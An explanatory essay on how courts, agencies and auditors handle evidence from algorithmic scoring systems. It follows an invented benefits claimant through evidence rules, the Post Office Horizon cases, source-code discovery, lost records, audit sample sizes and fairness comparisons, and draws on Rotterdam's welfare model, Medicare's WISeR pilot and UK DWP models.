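Suppose the benefits office decides that the woman in the invented case lied about where she lived, and a prosecutor charges her with fraud in a US federal court. The prosecutor wants the jury to hear that a computer scored her 83 out of 100 for "has left the country". The office has kept every record, but the judge must decide whether the jury may see them.

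Her lawyer can object on four grounds. The printout may not be what the program produced on 9 June. It may be hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party uses to prove that the statement is true. The program may be unreliable. And the defence may have had no fair chance to test it.

### Matching the records to the rules

Courts distrust hearsay mainly because the person who made the statement cannot be cross-examined. Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for routine business records. Someone who knew about the event must have supplied the information around the time it happened, and the organisation must keep such records regularly. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that it is untrustworthy. The clerk's entry of 10.03 would probably qualify, but an explanation that the clerk wrote months later for the trial would not.

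The score may not be hearsay, because the hearsay rule covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a man accused of illegally re-entering the United States said that agents had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. The prosecution produced a Google Earth image with a tack at the coordinates an agent had recorded. The appeals court held that the tack was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically, but that it would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it.

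A party must also show that the output is authentic. Under Rule 901(b)(9), it can do so by describing the process that produced the output and showing that the process gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. The standard is low, since the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the output authentic.

Rule 702, on expert witnesses, is much stricter. The party offering the testimony must show that it more likely than not will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

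| Rule | Record that could satisfy it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 803(6) | The clerk's entries, made on 9 June as part of the routine | Whether the clerk really searched the wage register |
| 901(b)(9) | The system file, the test results and the log of the June run | Whether the program suits a case like hers |
| 902(13) | A certificate from the engineer who runs the program, naming the version and input files | Whether the inference is right |
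| 702 | The list of data defects, the counts of right and wrong flags, and a successful replay | How much weight the jury should give the score |

In her case, the last row would help the defence. At a threshold of 70 the program flags 1,750 people, of whom 750 have left, and at 90 it flags 500, of whom 400 have left. So of the 1,250 people who, like her, score between the two thresholds, only 350 (28%) have left. The score is relevant, since only 1% of all claimants have left, but an expert who called it proof of emigration would have to explain why nearly three in four people with similar scores have not left.

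### Proposed Rule 707

The prosecutor might try to avoid Rule 702 by calling the clerk, who can read out "83" but doesn't know how the program works. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He says no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

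The federal committee that drafts changes to these rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish it, with the Department of Justice against, according to the law firm Proskauer. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

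The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics objected to the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers any computer printout. The American Association for Justice, an association of trial lawyers, worried about the effect on surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit. Others expected that only rich litigants could afford the experts.

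The Department of Justice argued that the problem had not yet appeared in court, and that judges could already require an expert when needed. Federal public defenders replied that they were already seeing such evidence. Their representative, Nicole Owens, distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone, which may need no expert, and an AI tool that infers relationships from the copied messages. The woman's score, unlike her flight record, is also an inference.

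Some critics also feared that the rule would let parties use AI evidence without an expert. The law professor Andrea Roth replied that parties can already do this, without any Rule 702 check. The cost objection also applies to having no rule, because a poor defendant may then have to pay an expert to challenge the output.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule. The new version covers "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments, and requires notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the tests resembled the case at hand. HMRC would have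 struggled with the last point because it changed its safeguards after the pilot.

The committee did not ask to publish the redraft, and in June 2026 its parent committee agreed to take no action for now. Both wanted to hear from technologists and trial lawyers at an autumn conference, which LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* dates to 15 October. Officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, which cited burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Utah's legislature had already adopted a Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence for the state's courts in March 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

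Bellin would use hearsay law to fill the gap. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit, because its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

The committee was also considering a rule on deepfakes, which are convincing AI forgeries. If the prosecutor called the woman's ferry ticket a deepfake, the working draft would first require the prosecutor to present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that AI had fabricated it. The woman would then have to show that the ticket was more likely than not authentic. Of the 931 federal trial judges who responded to a survey, 15 had dealt with a deepfake challenge. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) also reported few cases so far, although OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for courts.

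### Hearings where these rules do not apply

Appeals over lost benefits usually go to an administrative hearing, where an official rather than a jury decides and the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply. The Administrative Procedure Act lets federal agencies receive "any oral or documentary evidence", so a printout that reads "83, has left the country" can go directly into the record.

The main limit applies later, when the decision must rest on substantial evidence. In *Consolidated Edison v. NLRB* (1938), the Supreme Court defined this as evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion", and added that uncorroborated hearsay or rumour is not enough. But reliable hearsay can be. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the court let an agency refuse disability benefits based on written reports by doctors who had examined the claimant but never testified.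 The claimant had not used his right to summon them.

*Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) comes closer to the problem of a secret model. Michael Biestek, a former construction worker, had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could still do. The figures came partly from the expert's private surveys, which she refused to hand over because they were confidential. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony and that judges should weigh it case by case. An agency could cite this ruling to defend a score from a model that it won't disclose. The claimant could answer that Biestek's lawyer was at least able to question the expert.

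On the invented figures, the score alone should fail the test, since a reasonable person who knew that 28% of such people had left would not conclude that this woman had left. But the hearing officer has to know that figure, and if the office never counted its wrong flags, a score of 83 out of 100 looks like strong evidence. Courts also defer to agencies on this question. They uphold a decision if a reasonable person could have reached it, even if the judges would have decided otherwise.

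Some states are stricter. New Jersey, for example, does not let an agency base a finding on hearsay alone. But if machine output isn't hearsay, that rule may not stop an agency from relying on a program's score alone. A better rule would require the agency to produce the program's error counts and at least one piece of evidence from another source.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

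English criminal courts presume that a computer worked properly unless someone produces evidence that it did not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this common-law presumption.

The Post Office benefited from this when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, the people who ran its branches. From 1999 it had them use Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now called Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office inferred that the sub-postmaster had stolen the money or falsified the accounts. Faults in Horizon led to hundreds of wrongful convictions, as SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) recounts.

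The Post Office accused Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for records that might reveal faults in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, and got only some of them. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, had meanwhile been keeping a log of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

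The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had breached its duty to disclose material that might help the defence, which contributed too. The presumption made that breach much more damaging. A defendant could rebut the presumption only with evidence of a fault, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* observes that such evidence is unlikely to be available without access to the system. Misra needed the error log to challenge Horizon, but the prosecution side held it.

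England had a stricter rule until 2000. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, the party offering a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical. That objection has some merit, because courts see phone records and breath-test printouts every day, and examining each machine at trial would be wasteful. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, proposed three tiers of scrutiny based on the system's complexity, with the burden on the prosecution.

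The government began reviewing the presumption in January 2025. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed bringing back section 69, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March they proposed a milder amendment, which would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. The court would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This would have dealt with most of the worry about wasted trials. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords that the minister preferred to act through procedure rules. He also said the minister had told him about the rules in other countries. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and in Germany systems must meet formal test protocols (Hansard). The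 sponsor withdrew the amendment.

The procedure rules have not changed the position so far. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that the committee, which writes the rules, approved amendments on computer output for consultation. The amendments were meant to promote compliance with existing hearsay law, and members warned of "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove in every case that the computer worked. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. The committee had concluded in June that its rules cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law. If the same is true of computer evidence, ending the presumption will probably take a statute or a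 ruling by a senior court.

The argument has moved on to Capture, an older Post Office accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish complained in the March debate that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal, although it had earlier said it had no information about the system (Hansard).

### Getting access to the system

Police often say that a facial recognition match is only a lead and that they won't use it as evidence. If the prosecution never offers the match at trial, admissibility rules such as Rule 702 don't apply to it, even though it may have determined whom the police arrested.

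A New Jersey appeals court decided *State v. Arteaga* in June 2023. After a robbery in 2019, local detectives sent camera footage to the New York police. An analyst there ran a still image through facial recognition software and reported Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Witnesses then picked Arteaga from a set of photographs. The trial judge refused the defence's request for the software's name, source code and error rates, any edits to the image, the list of other candidates, details of the database, and the analyst's qualifications.

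The appeals court reversed this ruling. It held that the material was directly relevant to the technology's reliability, and therefore to Arteaga's guilt or innocence. The technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the material would help him without seeing it. The list of candidates may be more useful to a defence lawyer than the source code. If the program ranked Arteaga fifth, for example, police should have looked at four other people first.

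Companies usually object that their code is a trade secret. A judge can meet this objection with a protective order, which limits who may see the material, where they may see it, and what they may copy. The same New Jersey court had issued one in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case involving TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely a mixed DNA sample is to include a given person's DNA. The company argued that validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable, and that competitors could exploit a leak. The court ordered the company to let the defence's experts examine the code. A California court had refused access to the same program's code in 2015.

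Validation studies are strong evidence, and in most cases more useful than thousands of lines of code. But a court that relies on them has to take somebody's word for which program they tested. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered disclosure of the code of a DNA program that the city had developed. A defence expert found that the program discarded some data in a way its published description had not mentioned. The judge in the Houston teachers' case wrote that if a supplier's secrecy rules out a fair procedure, the agency has to give up the policy.

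### When the records are missing

Courts have an old remedy, called an adverse inference, against people who destroy evidence. The court assumes, or lets the jury assume, that the missing record would have hurt the party that lost it.

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now limits when US federal civil courts can presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. It applies only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep information that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, and the information cannot be replaced. Even then, the court may make the presumption only if the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. If the party was careless, the court can only repair the harm, for example by letting the jury hear about the deletion.

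Suppose the woman sues, and the office has deleted the June logs. If it deleted them on schedule before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit, it will probably face no penalty. If it deleted them on schedule after her lawyer wrote, it failed in its duty to keep them, but she still has to prove intent to get the inference. Software can also lose evidence without anybody intending it. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a fault in the English court service's IT that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten.

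Criminal defendants in the United States can find it hard to get a remedy when the state fails to preserve evidence. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate clothing that might have cleared Larry Youngblood of assaulting a child. The Supreme Court held that failing to preserve potentially useful evidence does not violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith. Better DNA tests on the remaining evidence exonerated Youngblood in 2000.

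Rule 37(e) covers lost records, so it doesn't help if the office never made one. The Supreme Court dealt with missing records in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), where an employer had not kept the proper records of working hours that the law required. The Court let the workers prove their hours by reasonable inference, and left it to the employer to disprove them. Similarly, if the law requires a record of a benefit decision and the office has none, a tribunal could accept the claimant's reasonable account unless the office disproves it. When a US court reviews an agency's decision, the *Chenery* rule also prevents the agency from filling the gap with new reasons.

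Rule 803(7) also lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something did not happen, provided the organisation regularly recorded events of that kind. If the wage register logs every search and has no entry for 10.02, the woman can use this to argue that the clerk never looked. The border agency never recorded ferry passengers, so the prosecutor can use the lack of a return flight in its data to show that she did not fly home, but not to prove that she stayed abroad.

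## Auditing many decisions and publishing the results

The woman's decision record can't show how often the program is wrong, or whether it treats people in port towns worse than people inland. To find that out, somebody has to check many cases against the facts.

The check has to be repeated because error rates change over time. If a new ferry route opens in spring, more residents will come home by sea and more of them will look absent, even though nobody has changed the program. Each new decision record will still look like last year's. The number of flags may not reveal the problem either. HMRC overlooked its five-year search partly because the share of claimants who matched had barely changed.

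### How to run the audit

An audit of the run on 9 June could go like this:

1. The auditor defines the population as everyone the program scored that day, including people who never answered the office's letter, and writes down in advance what will count as an error.
2. Someone outside the benefits team draws cases at random, some from the people the program flagged and some from the rest.
3. Staff remove the score, the flag and the office's decision from each file, and shuffle the cases together.
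4. Reviewers contact each person and decide where they were living on 9 June. A second reviewer decides some of the same cases independently, which shows how often reviewers disagree.
5. The auditor compares the reviewers' answers with the program's, first for everyone and then group by group.
6. The published report gives the raw counts, the margin of error and the number of people nobody could reach.

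The reviewers need fresh evidence in step 4, because if they only reread the office's files, they will miss the ferries just as the clerk did. They also shouldn't know whom the program flagged, or they will look harder for signs of emigration in those cases. This audit measures the whole process, including errors caused by facts the office never knew, whereas planting test cases in the clerks' queue measures only the clerks.

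### How many cases to check

The number of cases depends on the error rate the auditor expects, *p*, and the margin of error the auditor will accept, *d*. At the usual 95% confidence level, the formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 385 cases. The population size hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 385 cases is enough for 100,000 claimants or ten million. Halving the margin to 1.5 points takes four times as many cases, about 1,540.

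The hypothetical program's flags are wrong 57% of the time, and error rates near 50% are harder to estimate precisely. A sample of 385 cases gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

People the program didn't flag are harder to audit. Only 250 of those 98,250 people have left the country, so a random sample of 385 would contain about one of them. The auditor can find more by sampling each score range separately, since most of the missed emigrants scored just below the threshold.

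| Score | People | Sampled | Found abroad in the sample | Estimate for the whole group | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70 (flagged) | 1,750 | 385 | 165 | 750 | 675 to 825 |
| 50 to 70 | 3,150 | 385 | 18 | 147 | 90 to 230 |
| Below 50 | 95,100 | 385 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 740 |

Some people with low scores may have left, even though the sample of 385 in the last row included none who had. If more than about 740 had left, the sample would probably have included at least one, but the auditor can't rule out a smaller number. The program may therefore miss anywhere from 90 emigrants to more than 900. An honest report would give that range instead of adding up the estimates and stating that the program misses 147.

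Reviewing the 1,155 cases at 15 minutes each would take one person about eight weeks. People who don't answer are a bigger obstacle. If reviewers can't reach 40 of the 385 people flagged, the share of wrong flags could fall anywhere in a range about 10 percentage points wide, even before sampling error. Second and third phone calls are worth making before reviewers draw a larger sample.

### Comparing groups

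Suppose the full results for port towns and the rest of the country look like this.

| | Port towns | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 89,000 |
| Residents wrongly flagged | 600 | 400 |
| Share of residents wrongly flagged | 6% | 0.4% |
| Emigrants correctly flagged | 75 | 675 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 89% | 37% |

A sample of 385 flags would include about 148 from port towns, which is plenty to detect a gap this large. But a group that accounts for 5% of flags would contribute only about 19 people, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The auditor should draw extra cases from small groups and correct for that when calculating the overall rate.

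The two measures agree here, but they can also conflict. Suppose a model refers 10% of foreign claimants and 5% of British ones for a review, and half the referrals in each group are correct. Referrals are equally accurate for both groups, but 5% of all foreign claimants go through a needless review, compared with 2.5% of British ones. Whether that is fair is a political question, and people can argue about it only if the office publishes both measures.

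The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found a pattern like this in a model that screens requests for advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff rejected about the same share of referred requests from both groups. The result was worse for some age groups, because the model referred them more often and those referrals were less often correct. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", but said it would retrain the model.

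Parts of the method are good. Staff receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests, and the department doesn't tell them which are which or that a model referred any of the requests. It reports 95% confidence intervals, and calls a difference notable if one group's rate is less than 0.8 or more than 1.25 times the other's. But age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law that it could measure, because too few of the people referred had answered its optional questions on things like ethnicity and disability. Auditors who phone a few hundred people could ask them these questions directly, explain why, and store the answers separately from their benefit files.

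The department also says that the model is around three times as good as random selection at finding risky requests. That would be true if 60% of the referrals were fraudulent, compared with 20% of the random cases. It would also be true if the figures were 3% and 1%, in which case 97 of every 100 people referred would be honest.

The department published the assessment only after outside pressure. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department promised to release such analyses after a parliamentary committee criticised it for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning.

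### Why appeals and confirmed fraud mislead

Offices often use figures they already have instead of drawing a sample. Suppose the benefits office suspends all 1,750 people it flagged, 200 of them appeal, and 150 win. The office can say it corrected fewer than 9% of its suspensions, while a critic can say 75% of appeals succeeded. Neither figure is close to the true error rate of 57%, because appeals come from people who understood the letter, had the time and thought they would win.

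Counts of confirmed fraud have a similar flaw, since investigators confirm fraud only where they look. In Rotterdam, around 21% of welfare recipients whom the city investigated at random had broken a rule, sometimes by accident. In the data the city used to train its fraud model, the figure was about 50%. Those data also included people investigated because of anonymous tips, and whole groups that the city had targeted, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If investigators search one group more thoroughly, they find more violations there, and a model trained on the results directs them back to that group.

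### How journalists tested Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam built this model with the consulting firm Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Each year the city investigated around 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands.

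Lighthouse Reports (2023), a group of investigative journalists, made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries for material on models of this kind. Out of dozens of cities, only Rotterdam handed over a working model, and that took almost two years. The city first released the source code, a list of the 315 inputs and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data, to protect people's privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists found the real data in the code behind the charts, row by row but without names or postcodes. The city said this disclosure "should not have happened".

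Lighthouse Reports then tested the model in two ways. It first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. It also changed one fact at a time. For gender, it made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both, so any difference in scores could come only from gender. It counted a score as high-risk if it would have been in the top 10% of scores for the original data.

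| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch and good Dutch, other facts unchanged | 2.2 times as likely to be high-risk |
| Women and men, other facts unchanged | 1.25 times as likely |
| Parents' share of the high-risk group, real data | 1.7 times their share of the data |
| The same measure when only parenthood changes (one child) | 1.09 times |
| A migrant mother and a single Dutch man, several facts changed | More than 5 times as likely |

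The two rows on parents show why both tests are useful. Being a parent raised the score only slightly, and most of the gap came from other facts that often accompany parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The result for women is right at the threshold of what the British department would call notable. The result for language is much more serious, because poor Dutch is a rough proxy for a migrant background in the Netherlands.

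The model also performed poorly. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If that means 1.5 times the 21% rate of rule-breaking among people picked at random, about two-thirds of the people the model selected had broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, who helped invent model cards, saw a chart of the model's performance and called it "essentially random guessing". Age affected the score more than any other input, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative dataset would have had about 880.

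These tests show whom the model flagged, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups, because the city never released the results of the investigations behind the data. Women might have broken the rules more often than men, or investigators might have scrutinized women more closely. The journalists tested only the version used in 2020 and 2021, although the city retrained the model every year.

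The city already knew about some of the problems. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, a public watchdog, had warned that fluency in Dutch could lead to unwanted discrimination. According to a story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors found that some of its data risked biased results and that people couldn't tell whether it had flagged them. Rotterdam told the journalists that its internal checks had found bias it couldn't remove. The model's code included a ready-made test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scores, but Lighthouse Reports learned that the city had never run it. France's social security agency admitted that it had never audited its own model for bias.

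With less disclosure, much of this would have stayed hidden.

| Material | What it allowed outsiders to find |
|---|---|
| List of inputs, code and evaluations | Caseworkers' subjective remarks fed into the score, and the model performed poorly. |
| Charts of each variable | The training data contained hardly any young people. |
| The model itself | Changing only a person's gender or language changed the score. |
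| Rows of data, released by accident | How real groups compared, and how the model scored realistic combinations of facts |
| Results of the investigations, withheld | Nothing. They would have shown error rates by group. |

The Court of Audit could identify language as a risk, but measuring how much language raised someone's chance of an investigation required the model. Rotterdam deserves some credit for being the most open city the journalists dealt with, and its openness brought it the worst publicity. Feathers (2023) notes in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming.

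### What public registers leave out

A public register lets outsiders see which systems exist. Canada's federal government launched one in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. The entries come from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations. Each entry covers details such as the system's purpose, developer, data sources and expected results. Around 21% of the systems use personal information, and the entries for another 24% don't specify the data used.

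Das and colleagues found that the entries contain a lot about technology and efficiency but little about the people who work with it. They rarely cover how staff learn to interpret the output or what happens when it is wrong. Many list no limits or risks, even for systems that classify or summarise, which are bound to make mistakes. According to one entry, software verifies identity documents "when certain criteria are met", but the entry doesn't cover poor images or new kinds of forgery.

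The study counts 86% of the systems as internal, but that label can be misleading. A border officer may be the only user of a tool that flags travellers, but the tool still affects whose bags get searched. The border agency's name-matching tool, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

The study covers the register's entries, not how the systems work, and the researchers' reading of those entries is partly interpretation. A short entry can also be useful if it links to fuller records. The entry for the employment insurance model discussed earlier describes it as identifying claims where a recalculation would change nothing. The accuracy figure and the copied paragraphs that made it possible to criticise the project are in the published impact assessments. Linking each entry to the assessment, the latest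 audit and the error counts would take very little work.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template for describing tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. Government policy, rather than a statute, requires central departments to use it, and local police forces can use it voluntarily. Departments may withhold information on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law, for example if publishing it would harm national security or help criminals. The EU database, by contrast, is required by law under the AI Act, whose duties for benefits systems have not started yet.

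| | British standard | EU database |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Local forces outside the requirement | Closed section |
| Migration and borders | The Home Office is covered but can withhold information | Closed section |
| Who can read a secret entry | There may be no entry to read | The European Commission and national regulators |
| Wrong flags for each group | Not required | Not required |

The British approach is better in principle for migration, because officials have to justify each omission and can't rely on a blanket exemption, but it works only if departments comply. In *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch accuses the benefits department of refusing to publish details it should, and of going to court to withhold information about the advances model's data risks. The EU exempts far more from public view, but at least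 a regulator can read what the police have registered.

### Medicare's records, released through a lawsuit

Since January 2026, doctors in six US states have needed advance approval for certain treatments to be sure that Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, will pay. In a pilot called WISeR, private companies use AI to review the requests, and a human clinician must review every denial. Hanson explains in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim.

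The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued in March for the programme's records, saying the public needed answers about how the experiment worked. In September it published about 1,000 pages. According to EFF, two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. The companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages. They include letters in which Medicare's managers questioned one company's "denial patterns" and told another that 459 cases still had no decision letter.

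The records are strong evidence of serious delays, but much weaker evidence about accuracy. The programme targets treatments that Medicare considers wasteful or open to fraud, so some high denial rates could be justified. Approval rates are also hard to interpret. The company handling Ohio told Medicare before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was finished, so its early figures would not measure how well the AI works. Hanson points out that we can't tell from the letters whether anyone lost care they needed.

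Appeals can't show how often a company wrongly denies requests, because some wrongly denied patients don't appeal. The payment rules make this problem worse. A company loses its fee for a denial if the patient wins on appeal, so if it wrongly denies 1,000 requests and 100 of the patients appeal and win, it still gets paid for the other 900. Poor quality scores can also reduce its pay, but EFF found that the reduction is only 5% to 10%. Medicare could estimate the real error rate by having independent doctors decide a random sample of the denied requests again, without seeing the company's decision.

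EFF had also asked for any tests for accuracy or bias, but says little is known about how the algorithms work or what data they were trained on. More records are on the way, but some of what EFF wants may not exist, and American freedom-of-information law doesn't require an agency to run a test in order to release the results. Members of Congress were also asking for more data, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

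### A question about Universal Credit

The British benefits department is testing a second model on live cases to choose which Universal Credit claims to review. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

In October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department doesn't use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave figures for planned savings and the overall level of benefit fraud, but not the ones Spencer had asked for. The answer may well be accurate, since both models send cases to staff for a review, which isn't a fraud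 investigation. But an MP couldn't tell from the answer alone that the department uses machine learning to select people for checks.

Even a full reply would have covered only people the models had picked. To judge the models, Parliament also needs results from a random group. The department's top official admitted this problem for advances in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), writing that without a formal programme of random checks, "we cannot give precise statistics" on how many requests are fraudulent. The official also reported that the advances model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. This figure helps in deciding how much inconvenience to honest claimants the model is worth.

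Random checks are easiest to include during a live test. If the department sent a few hundred randomly chosen claims to the same reviewers, without telling them which claims the new model had picked, it would know within months whether the model beats chance and for which claimants. Amsterdam ended its project after a pilot produced poor results of this kind.

### Gaming and privacy

Error rates by group are safe to release, as Cofone and Strandburg argue. Publishing the model might help people cheat, depending on whether they can falsify its inputs. Claimants can't change their age, and pretending to speak better Dutch is hard in an interview. But they can lie about how many people share their home, and a model file would show them exactly how much that lie would change the model's output.

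One compromise is to publish a model only after the office retires it. Rotterdam had already paused its model when it released the file. Waiting protects the current model less than it seems to, because new versions tend to resemble old ones. About 70% of the inputs in Rotterdam's 2017–2018 model were still in the 2020–2021 version. Publication also comes too late for the people the old model flagged. An office that keeps its current model secret should therefore let independent auditors test it now, and publish their counts.

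Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold data than the risk of gaming. Rotterdam's data had no names, but someone who knew a neighbour's age, languages, number of children and length of time at an address could probably find that neighbour's row and read about their debts or mental health. The journalists stored the data securely and decided to delete them after publication, but a city can't count on everyone to do the same.

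Outsiders can sometimes audit a system without the real data. Lighthouse Reports repeated its tests on synthetic data, which describes invented people who statistically resemble the real ones, and mostly got similar results. In one exception, women were more likely than men to be high-risk in the real data, but men were slightly more likely to be high-risk in the synthetic data when the journalists compared the groups without adjusting for other differences. A city could publish synthetic data for anyone to explore, and let accredited researchers check important findings on the real data in a secure room.

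Published tables can also identify people. If the office reports that it wrongly flagged two people in a village of 300, the neighbours may know who they are. The office can instead publish a combined figure for the village and the surrounding district, and give the auditor the exact figure for the village.
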